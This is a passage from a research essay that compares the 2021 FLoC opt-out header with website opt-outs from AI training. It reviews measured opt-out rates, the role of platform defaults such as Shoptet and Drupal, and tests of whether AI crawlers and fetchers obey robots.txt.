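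Other limits would remain even if every search company split its crawlers. Cloudflare protects only its customers, and it can refuse only the bots it recognizes, so a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser may get through. It also does nothing about copies that companies already hold or about content on other people's sites. Cloudflare has a commercial interest as well. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) observes that the company publishes figures on how many pages AI companies take for each visitor they send back, and also sells the remedy. That interest at least favors blocking, because sites pay Cloudflare.

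Blocking cannot fully replace robots.txt either, as *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also notes. Google-Extended, for example, has no crawler of its own to block. According to Lee, when a site's robots.txt and its blocks disagree, some crawlers treat the mismatch as a reason to disregard the file or try to get around the block. Such mismatches are common. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that 88% of the refusals that on-demand fetchers met came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow those fetchers.

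Chowdhury's proposal would let any server do part of what Cloudflare does. Crawlers would cryptographically sign their requests and declare a purpose, and the server would check the signature before sending the page. The checks took less than a millisecond per request in a prototype, so delay is not much of an obstacle. But a signature only proves who made the declaration, not that it is true. A site could refuse unsigned requests and compare a company's later behavior with its stated purpose. Once the company had lawfully received a page, its use in a model would remain a matter of contract. Chrome didn't have this problem with the advertising company's script, because it could withhold the label.

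### What FLoC should and should not predict

Four expectations from FLoC rest on how people behave when they are included by default, and these should carry over to AI training.

1. Few sites act. Staying in costs an owner no effort and has no immediate visible effect, while getting out takes some knowledge and a change to the site. The share should be higher for AI than it was for FLoC, since owners are protecting their own work. Some will want to be included, such as a shop that hopes a chatbot will recommend its sofas.

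2. Platform defaults produce many of the signals. In 2021 EFF pointed out that some hosting companies gave customers no direct control of headers, so on those sites only the host could object. A host that changes one setting can object for thousands of customers, including those who never considered the question. Robots.txt works the same way when a hosting company or network writes the file. Cloudflare, for instance, starts new customers with no blocks unless they report earning money from ads, in which case it sets training to "Disallow".

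3. Signals outlive what they address. A browser ignores a header it has no use for, so nothing broke on sites that kept the FLoC header after the trial ended. A robots.txt line naming a retired crawler does no harm either, and nobody gets an error message that would prompt them to remove it.

4. Exits tied to something valuable go unused. For Chrome users, leaving FLoC at first meant giving up third-party cookies. Blocking Googlebot to avoid AI training costs a site its place in Google Search, so very few owners should do it.

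Two other features of the FLoC trial depended on the browser, and it would be a mistake to expect them from AI crawlers.

5. The signal is obeyed. Chrome applied the header automatically on every page that sent it. With AI, obedience should vary from company to company. It should be best among well-known training crawlers, whose operators have made public promises, and worse among on-demand fetchers and crawlers that hide their identity.

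6. Gatekeepers can stop the system. Browser makers kept FLoC out of their products by declining to run it. Cloudflare can make a crawler's work harder across a fifth of web domains if the customers agree, but developers can still train on the rest of the web and on the copies they hold.

The remaining expectation could go either way.

7. Legal doubt keeps a system out of a region. Google left Europe, with its stricter privacy law, out of the FLoC trial, and Chrome could do that by checking where a user was. A crawler in Virginia can copy a German newspaper as easily as an American one, so leaving Europe out of a product does not leave European websites out of the training data. On the other hand, European copyright law attaches conditions to the copying itself, and a company that wants to sell its model in Europe has a reason to take those conditions seriously wherever its crawlers run.

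## How many sites opt out, and who sets the signal

If site owners respond to AI training as they did to FLoC, few of them will opt out, and publishing tools and hosting companies will send many of the opt-out signals. Researchers can check both predictions by counting the signals, which are public and can be read by a program that requests a site's home page and robots.txt. The percentages depend heavily on which sites a researcher picks. In October 2026, 0.70% of the German sites in one very large crawl opted out of AI training, but 31% of the most popular German sites did.

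### The FLoC header in 2021

*Who is sharing data with Google's FLoC ad algorithm?*, a report by the advertising research firm Adalytics, found the `interest-cohort=()` header on ten of the 100,000 most popular domains on April 7, 2021, eight days after Google announced the trial. Six organizations owned the ten domains. The Guardian newspaper and Brave each owned three, and the other four belonged to the search company DuckDuckGo, the discussion site MetaFilter, the news site The Markup and a Japanese internet registry. EFF, which was campaigning against FLoC, did not send the header, and neither did the data protection authorities of Ireland, Germany, France and Belgium.

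Their silence probably mattered less than it seems, because Chrome left out most sites without ads when computing cohorts. Adalytics disputed this after finding that visits to ad-free sites changed a test browser's cohort, but its test may have caused the change. Adalytics read the cohort by calling Chrome's cohort function on each page, and under Google's rules any page that called the function counted toward the cohort, even without ads.

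Helme's *What the FLoC*, another count from that spring, found the header on 86 of the top million sites. IKEA and the Guardian together owned more than twenty of these, under various national and older domain names. Several others were servers for the social network Mastodon, which rarely carry ads. Helme added the header to his own sites but doubted it would do anything, because they had no ads. So some of these opt-outs, perhaps many, were symbolic and changed no visitor's cohort.

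The number then rose quickly, and by the end of April the same crawler listed 2,354 sites, according to *Detecting the FLoC opt-out HTTP Header* (2021), a thread on the HTTP Archive forum. HTTP Archive loads millions of websites every month and stores what their servers send. Its own crawl in May found the header on 7,258 of the 7,205,383 pages it loaded as a phone would (0.10%) and on 11,229 of the 6,242,688 it loaded as a desktop computer would (0.18%).

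Popular sites were far more likely to opt out. HTTP Archive's *Privacy*, a chapter of its 2021 Web Almanac, reports that 4.10% of the top 1,000 sites had opted out, against less than 1% of all sites. It also found that 62 sites on desktop and 64 on mobile had signed up to test FLoC. The sites that opted out in May outnumbered these testers by more than a hundred to one, though the two counts come from different crawls. Google had correctly predicted before the trial that few pages would use the opt-out function.

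### The header outlived FLoC

Many servers went on sending the header after Google had dropped FLoC. In 2024, according to HTTP Archive's *Security* chapter for that year, 2.8% of desktop hosts and 2.5% of mobile hosts sent a Permissions-Policy header of some kind, and for 21% of those the FLoC opt-out was the entire policy. The HTTP Archive chapter for 2025 puts the header on 3.7% of mobile sites, with the FLoC opt-out as the whole policy in 11.56% of cases. Multiplying gives the share of all sites:

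```
2024, desktop:  2.8% × 21%    = 0.59%
2024, mobile:   2.5% × 21%    = 0.53%
2025, mobile:   3.7% × 11.56% = 0.43%
```

These are minimum figures, because they leave out sites that refused FLoC in the same header line as camera or microphone access, as 15 of Helme's 86 did. Even so, the header was three to five times as common in 2024 as in May 2021, when Chrome was running FLoC. The comparison is rough because HTTP Archive now crawls many more sites, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

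The share of mobile sites sending the bare FLoC opt-out dropped by only about a fifth. The opt-out's share of Permissions-Policy headers fell more sharply, from 21% to about 11%, mostly because other sites adopted these headers for other reasons.

Topics, which replaced FLoC, had its own opt-out, `browsing-topics=()`. In 2024, this was the entire policy for 3% of hosts with a Permissions-Policy header. Seven times as many sites were still opting out of FLoC, which no longer existed. The old header may still have had a useful side effect, because the Topics documentation said Chrome would treat a FLoC opt-out as an opt-out from Topics too.

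HTTP Archive partly attributes the header's survival to the controversy over FLoC. That explains why people added the header in 2021, but not why it became more common afterwards. Publishing software is a better explanation for the later growth, because it can keep adding the header to new sites after the controversy has ended.

### Drupal sent the header and WordPress did not

Drupal is free software for running websites, popular with universities and governments. From version 9.2, it sent the FLoC opt-out header by default (rachel_norfolk, 2021). Site owners who wanted to take part in FLoC had to set `block_interest_cohort` to FALSE in the configuration file settings.php. Drupal sent the header whether or not a site loaded any tracking scripts, so the opt-out also covered sites that FLoC would not have counted.

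Sites upgrade over months or years, so the header would have kept spreading well after the May 2021 count. The share of the later total that came from Drupal is unknown.

Drupal took longer to remove the header than to add it. In *Google is abandoning FLoC*, a Drupal developer, mcdruid, asked whether the header was still needed, and later noticed that Chrome had begun to print an error about it in the developer console. Another participant wanted to replace it with a header that refused Topics. A third wondered whether Topics was less controversial, in which case individual sites should decide. The developers removed the FLoC header from versions 9.5, 10.0 and 10.1 without a replacement, more than a year after the trial had ended. One participant reported that their site, on version 9.4.8, was still sending it. Backdrop CMS, a smaller publishing tool, also sent the header by default and later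 dropped it (*Permissions policy header*).

When an owner installed Drupal 9.2 and never opened settings.php, Drupal opted the site out of FLoC in 2021 and removed the opt-out at some later upgrade, without the owner deciding either. If Chrome applied the old header to Topics as documented, the upgrade also removed the site's opt-out from Topics, which was about to launch.

WordPress could have had a far larger effect. In April 2021 a contributor proposed that WordPress send the same header from every site. The contributor estimated that WordPress powered about 41% of the web and said the change needed only four lines of code, according to BetaNews' *FLoC off!* (2021). The contributor also wanted WordPress to treat FLoC as a security concern, so that the block would not have to wait for the next major release, and argued that anyone who wanted FLoC would probably know how to override the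 block.

Blocking FLoC in WordPress was only a proposal, and it met resistance. Some news outlets reported that WordPress was going to block FLoC, which Post Status, a newsletter for people who work with WordPress, called incorrect. WP Tavern's *WordPress Contributors Propose Blocking FLoC in Core* (2021) reported that Helen Hou-Sandi, a lead developer, discouraged calling the proposal a security matter and asked its supporters to justify the work of adding the block to older versions. Other commenters worried about small publishers who depend on advertising.

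Hou-Sandi opened a ticket to track the possible change and aimed it at version 5.8. That deadline passed in June 2021 without a consensus, and a developer moved the ticket to an unspecified future release. On February 2, 2022, soon after Google had replaced FLoC, another developer closed the ticket, WordPress' *Consider implications of FLoC* (2022), with the label "wontfix". WordPress therefore never sent the header by default, though site owners could add it with a plugin.

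### AI opt-outs in five countries

The most detailed evidence on who sets AI opt-outs comes from Lawenda's October 2026 crawl of five national domains. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if it blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, published the line `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`, or used one of a few rarer tags and files with the same purpose. Lawenda did not count rules that blocked every crawler, because they are not specific to AI.

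By that definition, 45,837 of the 3,445,751 reachable sites (1.3%) opted out. The rate was 3.82% in the Czech Republic, 2.94% in Slovakia, 2.08% in Poland, about 1.0% in Hungary and 0.70% in Germany. A language model checked 300 sites without seeing the program's results and agreed with the program on 299. Opt-outs in a site's terms of service, where a crawler is unlikely to look, were even rarer, and counting them would have added little.

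Lawenda then asked who had written each signal, which most earlier counts had not tried to establish. Shops on the same platform tend to have nearly identical robots.txt files, so a file can be matched to the template it came from. There were four possibilities:

- a platform or hosting company set the opt-out by default;
- a platform offered the opt-out and the owner switched it on;
- the same file appeared on several sites, which suggests a plugin or a copied list;
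- the file was unique to one site.

Platform defaults accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany, where the most common source was a file unique to one site. Counting these files is a generous measure of what owners do themselves, because 43% of them appeared to come from a generator. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences such as blank lines and the site's own address, unique files with an opt-out remained on only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites, not much above the 0.10% to 0.18% of pages that refused FLoC in May 2021.

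### One shop platform, most of the Czech opt-outs

Shoptet is a Czech company that hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Among the shops that Lawenda identified as Shoptet's, about 60% of the Czech ones, 62% of the Slovak ones and 67% of the Hungarian ones had a line allowing search and refusing AI training. In archived copies of 25 shops, 23 gained the line between a capture in mid-August and one in the first half of September 2026, which fits a single software release. Shoptet's help pages describe the line as the default, and a trial shop opened on November 5 had it already selected.

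Without Shoptet's template, and assuming none of its shops would have opted out otherwise, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Both would then be close to Germany's. Accounting for each site's platform in a statistical model removed 90% of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany, and 84% of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. Czech and Slovak copyright law state the conditions for an opt-out differently, but the same company serves both markets.

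On other platforms, opt-out rates depend heavily on the default setting. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of its 2,558 Polish shops had the block. Squarespace, which hosts websites for small businesses and artists, offers a similar block but leaves it off by default, and 0.19% of its live sites used it. Cloudflare can add AI opt-outs to a customer's robots.txt on request, and between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites behind its network used this option, depending on the country.

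The share of all sites that send a signal depends on two numbers:

```
share of all sites = platform's share of sites × share of its sites with the signal
```

Shoptet's template put the opt-out on about 2.98% of reachable Czech sites (3.82% minus 0.84%), or more than three-quarters of the Czech sites that opted out. If those sites are 60.3% of its shops, Shoptet runs about 4.9% of the Czech sites on the list. If Shoptet had left the setting off and owners had switched it on at the 2.1% rate of Cloudflare's most willing customers, Shoptet shops that opted out would have made up about 0.1% of Czech sites (4.9% × 2.1%).

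WordPress ran 41% of the web. If it had adopted the proposal to send the FLoC header by default, and 60% to 95% of its sites had kept that default, 25% to 39% of all websites would have sent the header. If the header had instead been a setting that 2.1% of owners switched on, the share would have been 0.9%. The 25% to 39% range is probably too high, because Shoptet controls its customers' servers, while WordPress owners run their own copies and some never update them. But even if only a quarter of WordPress sites had sent the header, that would have been 10% of the web, at least fifty times the share HTTP Archive found in May 2021.

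### Sites missing from the list

Lawenda's lists, taken from Common Crawl, tend to omit sites that block CCBot. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, the only one of the five that publishes its full list. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The Common Crawl list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

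Platform defaults also accounted for a smaller share of opt-outs in the random sample, 30% against 71% on the list. Files unique to one site accounted for 47% of the opt-outs in the sample. The random sample gives the better estimate for Slovakia, and the Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason. Even so, defaults chosen by a handful of companies produced 101 of the 335 opt-outs in the sample.

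The figure for Cloudflare needs a similar correction. The robots.txt that Cloudflare writes for its customers blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the Slovak sample that used it were absent from Common Crawl's list. Owners must therefore switch the setting on more often than the published maximum of 2.1%. But even ten times that rate, 21%, would be only about a third of the reach of Shoptet's default.

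### Why other counts disagree

AI opt-out rates published in 2025 and 2026 range from under 1% to more than 20%, mainly because researchers measured different things on different sites.

Many counts record which crawlers a robots.txt file names, not which it blocks. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) found GPTBot named on 4.5% of desktop sites and 4.2% of mobile sites, up from 2.9% and 2.7% a year earlier. Some of those files give GPTBot full access or keep it out of a single folder. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a random sample of software and finance startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Of the 569 sites with a usable result on October 7, 2026, 98 named GPTBot but only 11 blocked it.

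Startups are an extreme case because their websites are meant to be found. Only 18 of the 569 (3.2%) blocked any AI training crawler, and three blocked a crawler used for AI search. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so they have some interest in finding that firms want to be visible. But they fixed their method in advance, and the result is what one would expect of companies looking for customers.

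Popularity makes an even bigger difference. In HTTP Archive data from July 2025, Calvano found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites. In Lawenda's data, sites on the Tranco popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites, depending on the country. Of the 131 German sites in the worldwide top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. Lawenda also cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), who found GPTBot fully blocked on 10.6% of the top million sites, and Fletcher (2024), who found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. The high rate among news publishers is unsurprising, since they have the most to lose and often have lawyers and technical staff.

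| Source | Date | Sites | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | Oct. 2026 | 3.4 million, five national domains | Opt-out from AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% by country |
| Lawenda | Oct. 2026 | 7,787, random Slovak sample | Opt-out from AI training | 4.30% |
| Mehri and colleagues | Oct. 2026 | 569 startups | Blocks a training crawler | 3.2% |
| HTTP Archive | 2025 | Millions worldwide | Names GPTBot | 4.5% desktop, 4.2% mobile |
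| Calvano | July 2025 | Top 1,000 | Names GPTBot | Almost 21% |

These figures all miss sites that block crawlers at the network level but not in robots.txt. They also count large and tiny sites equally, so an AI company that loses a third of the most popular German sites loses far more text than the national rate of 0.70% suggests.

HTTP Archive offers the fairest comparison with FLoC because it has counted both signals. Among the top 1,000 sites, 4.10% refused FLoC in 2021, and almost 21% had rules for GPTBot in 2025. Sites reacted much faster to GPTBot. OpenAI published instructions for blocking it in August 2023, and Calvano found that almost 125,000 sites had rules for it by the end of that month. The count rose to 299,000 a month later and 578,000 by November. FLoC's opt-out was on about 11,000 desktop pages in its second month. Platforms set some of the GPTBot rules, and some rules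 allow the crawler, but neither could account for a gap that large. Site owners seem to care more about their own work than about their visitors' advertising profiles.

### Is a default the owner's choice?

A shop owner who has never heard of `Content-Signal` may be refusing AI training in a file that Shoptet wrote. The opt-out rate is 95% on IdoSell and 0.19% on Squarespace, which is hard to explain if these settings record what owners want. IdoSell's Polish merchants and Squarespace's customers may well differ in their views of AI, but not by a factor of 500. Most owners in both groups have evidently kept the default setting.

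About 1% of Shoptet's shops carried a line that allowed every use, including training, so at least a few merchants seem to have found the setting and disagreed with it. Well over a third of the shops had no such line at all, and it is unclear whether their owners removed it or the platform never added it. Some owners who kept the default may also have seen the setting and approved. Nobody has asked them, and Lawenda suggests surveying owners on hosted platforms, which would be the most direct way to find out.

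WordPress developers had the same argument about FLoC. One side cited the project's long-standing principle that developers should make technical decisions so that ordinary users don't have to. Others replied that FLoC was a privacy question, not a technical one, so site owners should choose. One participant objected that most people who run a WordPress site couldn't add a header through code, so the developers' choice of default would settle the matter for most sites.

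The same is true of AI training. A site with no robots.txt is open to every crawler, usually without its owner having decided anything. If a default refusal is weak evidence of an owner's wishes, so is a default acceptance, which is far more common. Anyone who dismisses Shoptet's opt-outs as the platform's opinion should be equally wary of treating the other 96% of Czech sites as willing contributors.

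Some defaults are still preferable to others because they do less harm when they are wrong. Refusing by default costs a merchant who wanted to be in the training data a little visibility, and the merchant can change the setting later. Text collected under a default that allows training cannot be taken back out of a finished model, even if the merchant would have refused. This favors refusing by default, at least where the setting doesn't affect search, as on Shoptet. The argument is weaker for a default that also blocks AI search crawlers, since a shop may then disappear from answers that bring it customers, without knowing why.

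A platform can also ask site owners directly instead of inferring their choice from silence. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Lawenda compares this with a disclosed default, which covers the most sites, and with leaving the setting off, which gives owners the most freedom, though few will ever turn it on. A question at sign-up records an actual decision, but only from new customers, who may be setting up a website in a hurry and may not own the copyright in everything on it.

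## Tests of whether AI crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt helps a site only if crawlers follow it, whether the owner wrote the line or Shoptet did. Researchers can test this fairly easily. They set up their own website, close it with a robots.txt file, and check the server's log to see which bots visit, whether each one requests the file, and whether it fetches pages anyway. In these logs, compliance varies by company, as the FLoC comparison suggested, and about as much by the purpose of the visit.

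### Two closed websites

Liu, Voelker and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two small websites with text, pictures and links, and linked to them from their own pages so that crawlers would find them. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a single rule for `*`, while the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The team waited for crawlers to visit from September 2024 to March 2025 and published the full results in the paper's 2025 version.

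Nine AI crawlers visited on their own, and seven of them obeyed: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. The researchers confirmed that the visit came from an OpenAI address but could not explain it, since ChatGPT-User is supposed to open a page only when a user asks, and they had not done so.

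Among the crawlers that gather text for training, only one large operator's disregarded robots.txt. The artists Liu and colleagues surveyed expected much worse compliance. Such findings can go out of date quickly. The 2024 version of the paper listed crawlers from Meta among those that did not respect robots.txt, and noted that one of them was slow to pick up changes to the file. In the 2025 version, Meta's crawlers complied.

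### Pages fetched for a waiting user

Most on-demand fetchers did far worse, but those of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant complied. When Liu and colleagues asked the two assistants to open pages on the closed sites in November 2024, both requested robots.txt first and then stopped. The team also tried the 5,000 most popular apps that other companies offer in ChatGPT's store, some of which fetch web pages with their own crawlers. They grouped the apps that could open a page by the domains and addresses they used, and found 23 separate crawlers. One obeyed robots.txt, one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

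These results are from 2024 and no longer hold for ChatGPT. By 2026, *Do Generative AI Assistants Respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca and colleagues) and *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) had examined assistants specifically. Between September 15 and November 10, 2026, Chen and colleagues asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (the company behind the chatbot Grok) and Google about pages on two websites they ran. Each page had a new address and a code nobody could guess, so a request for that address could only have come from the question about it, whatever name the visitor gave.

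Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and neither did any visitor that the team could trace to xAI.

The robots.txt file on the test sites allowed everything, so no bot had a rule to break. The result for OpenAI and xAI is still fairly solid, because a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow it, unless another of the company's programs had read it for the fetcher. The result for Anthropic is weaker. Claude-User evidently looks up the rules, but the test could not show whether it obeys a rule that blocks it, though Anthropic says its bots do.

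ChatGPT-User therefore read and obeyed robots.txt in late 2024 but did not read it two years later. One test used the ChatGPT app and the other used OpenAI's service for developers, which could explain some of the difference. But given OpenAI's current caveat about visits that a user starts, the simplest explanation is that the company changed its practice, which a site owner could not have learned from the site's robots.txt.

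Refusing requests at the server worked better. When the test server answered with "forbidden" or "not found", OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers sent one request and stopped, while xAI's sent between 4 and 14. A site owner who wants to keep ChatGPT-User out should probably have the server refuse its requests. None of the services waited when the server sent the standard header for telling clients to retry later.

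### Obedience also depends on the rule and on who is counting

A 2025 log study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found that scrapers followed some robots.txt directives and not others, and complied less as the rules became stricter. `Disallow: /` is about the strictest rule a robots.txt file can contain. Tools that analyze sites for search-engine optimization complied most, search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between. Some of the violations attributed to otherwise compliant bots came from impostors using their names.

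A study that relies on the User-Agent line alone may attribute another scraper's requests to GPTBot. Liu and colleagues compared visitors' IP addresses with the ones that companies publish or, where a company publishes none, with addresses that other people had associated with the crawler.

Some breaches are also accidents. According to PPC Land, search systems can take about a day to register a change to robots.txt, so a visit within hours of an edit is weak evidence that a crawler disobeys. The format is easy to misread. Liu and colleagues estimated that another research team's parser got about 10% of files wrong until the team corrected it. About 1% of the sites Liu and colleagues studied had mistakes in their own files, such as a missing slash at the start of a path.

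The share of crawlers that obey robots.txt can differ from the share of visits that do. Seven of the nine crawlers obeyed it, but Bytespider, the training crawler that ignored it, was the busiest AI-only crawler on Cloudflare's network in May 2024. That result would not have been very reassuring to a site owner concerned about the number of copies taken or the cost of bandwidth.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of requests from AI bots bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in late 2024. PPC Land gives a TollBit figure of 15% for AI page fetchers in Europe. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The figures also depend on how it defines a bypass. If it counts every visit by an on-demand fetcher to a page that robots.txt disallows, some of these bypasses are visits that the operator openly says robots.txt does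 not cover.

Still, an increase in disobedience is plausible. ByteDance's share of crawling shrank over the same year, so the rise probably has another source, and on-demand fetchers are the obvious candidate. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare data in which fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025. If training crawlers mostly obey and fetchers mostly don't, overall disobedience will rise as people use assistants more, even if no company changes its policy.

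### What the server log leaves out

Some AI crawlers do not identify themselves, so a study that recognizes bots by name will miss them. The bots it does count probably obey more often than AI crawlers in general, because their operators were willing to identify them. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem only because they could trigger the visits themselves, which nobody outside a company can do with its training crawler.

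A researcher who waits for crawlers also sees only those that happen to visit. Liu and colleagues had listed 24 AI user agents in 2024, and 15 of them never appeared in the six-month test. The logs therefore contain no evidence of whether Diffbot, PerplexityBot or Cohere's crawler obeys. The test also used two new sites without readers or reputation, which a company looking for good text would not seek out. A crawler that left those sites alone might still take a newspaper's archive.

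Three of the 24 names, including Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, could not have appeared in server logs because no crawler uses those names. They are signals about how a company may use content, and server logs can't show whether the company honors them.

An access rule that a crawler obeys still gives the site owner some protection. If GPTBot never fetched a page, OpenAI did not get the page from GPTBot, though it could have gotten a copy from another source.

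### Other ways into the data

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, calls robots.txt a leaky solution because it "only disallows direct scraping". A developer can still take a page from Common Crawl's archive, even if every crawler in the site owner's log obeyed robots.txt.

CCBot obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' test, so a site owner who uses that file to block it can expect to stay out of Common Crawl's future archives. Large sites seem to have understood this, because popular sites restricted CCBot and GPTBot more often than any other AI crawlers.

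The canary-token study shows the same thing in chatbots' answers, which outsiders can observe. The researchers put up 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting bot a different version. One bot might read that Alice comes from New York, another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later mentioned Los Angeles, the researchers knew which bot had supplied the text. After two months, they questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 returned something from the sites.

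Ten of the 18 AI systems tested repeated text that a search engine's crawler had collected. Claude's text came through Brave's crawler, an arrangement that was already public. Perplexity and Qwen returned text that had been given to Google's crawler, and neither company had disclosed a link to Google. A site owner who blocks every bot that Perplexity discloses may therefore still supply Perplexity through Google, and can stop that only by leaving Google's search results.

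After the researchers took half of the sites offline and closed the rest with robots.txt, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content, probably from stored copies. Three others, Meta's Llama, Amazon's Nova and IBM's Granite, returned content from the closed sites but nothing from the offline ones. This would happen if they fetched pages fresh despite robots.txt, but also if they kept copies and checked that a page still existed before using them. The researchers did not conclude that any particular bot had broken the rules, which seems right on this evidence.

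Copies of pages held for answering questions expire. TollBit found that ChatGPT reused a page for 30 minutes and Gemini for 15, while Claude was still using its copy after 16 days, when the test ended. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a page they fetched for another, and that a change to a page can take from half an hour to more than a day to appear in the answers. A training archive has no such expiry time, and its owner keeps it until there is a reason to delete it.

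Liu and colleagues point out that web pages could also reach training data through users' conversations. When ChatGPT-User opens a page, the text becomes part of a conversation. OpenAI says it does not train directly on pages that the assistant fetches, but companies do train on conversations, and those could include long quotes from a page. The researchers raise this as a possibility and did not measure it.

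### Applying an opt-out to text already collected

A developer can fix much of this by following Nottingham's suggestion and checking robots.txt files again before training. The developer lists the domains its pages came from, fetches each domain's current robots.txt, and deletes the pages of every site that now opts out. This removes copies made before the owner objected and copies from Common Crawl, because it doesn't matter how the page was obtained, but it misses reposts on other domains.

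It is hard to decide what counts as a refusal, because many robots.txt files name only one company's crawlers. If a university with no crawler of its own wants to train a model, a rule against GPTBot doesn't literally apply to it, and it could keep nearly everything. But if the university treats the rule as a sign of what the owner wants, it has to remove the site. Lapsed domains are also a problem because they have no robots.txt, and under the usual convention a missing file means crawling is allowed.

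Longpre and colleagues (2024), whose audit Chowdhury summarizes, examined 14,000 domains behind three widely used training collections (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). In April 2023 hardly any of the text came from sites whose robots.txt restricted AI crawlers. A year later more than 5% of it did, and for the most actively maintained domains the share was more than a quarter. Sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4, and they often contradicted the sites' robots.txt. So a developer who honors robots.txt gives up roughly a twentieth of the text, and one who also honors written terms may give up nearly half.

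*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examines how honoring crawling opt-outs affects a model's performance. The volume of text lost is only a rough guide to the effect. Losing 5% at random would hardly matter to a large model, but opt-outs disproportionately remove text from big, well-kept sites. According to Lawenda, the same audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, against 3.4% of domains picked at random. A model can learn the missing facts from open sites if they also appear there, but it can't when a few publishers hold most of the good text on a subject, as one might expect in specialized fields.

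The burden will also grow if more sites refuse, and it falls on developers who honor the refusals while their competitors keep old copies. The incentive to obey access rules is different. A crawler that ignores robots.txt leaves traces in thousands of logs, and its operator risks being blocked, whereas a developer can skip the second check without leaving such traces.

### Checking Chrome

Google designed the FLoC header and wrote the program that read it, but it could still have made a mistake or not done what it said. The evidence that Chrome honored the header consists mainly of Google's documentation and published code. In the outside measurements of 2021, Helme and HTTP Archive counted the sites that sent the header, and Adalytics tested whether visits to sites without ads changed a cohort, but none tested whether Chrome honored the header.

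Properly testing whether Chrome obeyed the opt-out header would have been easy, and no comparable test exists for AI training. In a minute, a tester could send the header with a page, call the cohort function from a script on that page, and see whether Chrome rejected the call. Checking whether Chrome also left the visit out of its cohort calculation would take a little arithmetic. The tester could give a fresh browser a history of ten domains that would all normally count, one of which sends the header. They could then compute the cohort by the published method, with and without that domain, and see which result matched the cohort the browser reported.

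The two answers will sometimes be the same by chance. As the formula for cohorts implied, dropping one domain in ten changes the result at least three times in four, so a single trial has at most a one-in-four chance of telling the tester nothing. Five trials with different histories bring that down to

```
(1/4)^5 = 1/1024
```

or about 0.1%. The tester would also have to allow for the page used to read the label, which counts as a visit, as it did in the Adalytics test.

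The equivalent test for GPTBot would be to train OpenAI's model twice, with example.com and without it, and compare the results. Outsiders lack the data and computers to do this. They have a log that shows GPTBot staying away, and OpenAI's promise about training, which the log can't confirm. Owners also have to recheck the log periodically because a crawler's behavior can change, as ChatGPT-User's did, whereas a given version of Chrome would have passed or failed the same test every time.

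## What opting out costs, and who cannot do it

Some people who want to opt out don't, because they would lose something else by leaving. The first way for Chrome users to leave the FLoC trial was to block all third-party cookies. EFF warned that this would break conveniences such as single sign-on, which lets people use one account to log in to many sites. Many privacy-minded people avoid that problem with browser extensions that block only some trackers, but no extension could hide a FLoC label.

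Website owners who opt out of AI systems may lose search features, links or visitors, and people without their own website often can't opt out at all.

### Exits that take something else with them

A site that blocks CCBot stays out of Common Crawl's archive, which is a major source of AI training data but is also used by researchers for other work. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) mentions studying the web's structure, monitoring online censorship and detecting phishing. Common Crawl publishes one archive for everybody, so a site owner can't allow phishing researchers and refuse AI companies. In Lawenda's random sample of Slovak sites, 166 of the 335 that opted out named CCBot.

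Research on opt-outs also loses data when sites block Common Crawl. Liu and colleagues used its snapshots to track robots.txt on 40,455 popular sites over two years, so they had to leave out sites that blocked its crawler, CCBot. Lawenda found that blocking CCBot was the only signal on 0.5% to 7.2% of the sites that opted out, depending on the country. Some of those owners may have objected to the archive rather than to AI.

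Google splits the choice among several controls. Site owners can refuse Gemini training through Google-Extended, but as Search Engine Journal explains, it never controlled whether their content appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, or in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google's older controls for search previews did apply to AI Overviews, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, but they also restricted previews in ordinary results.

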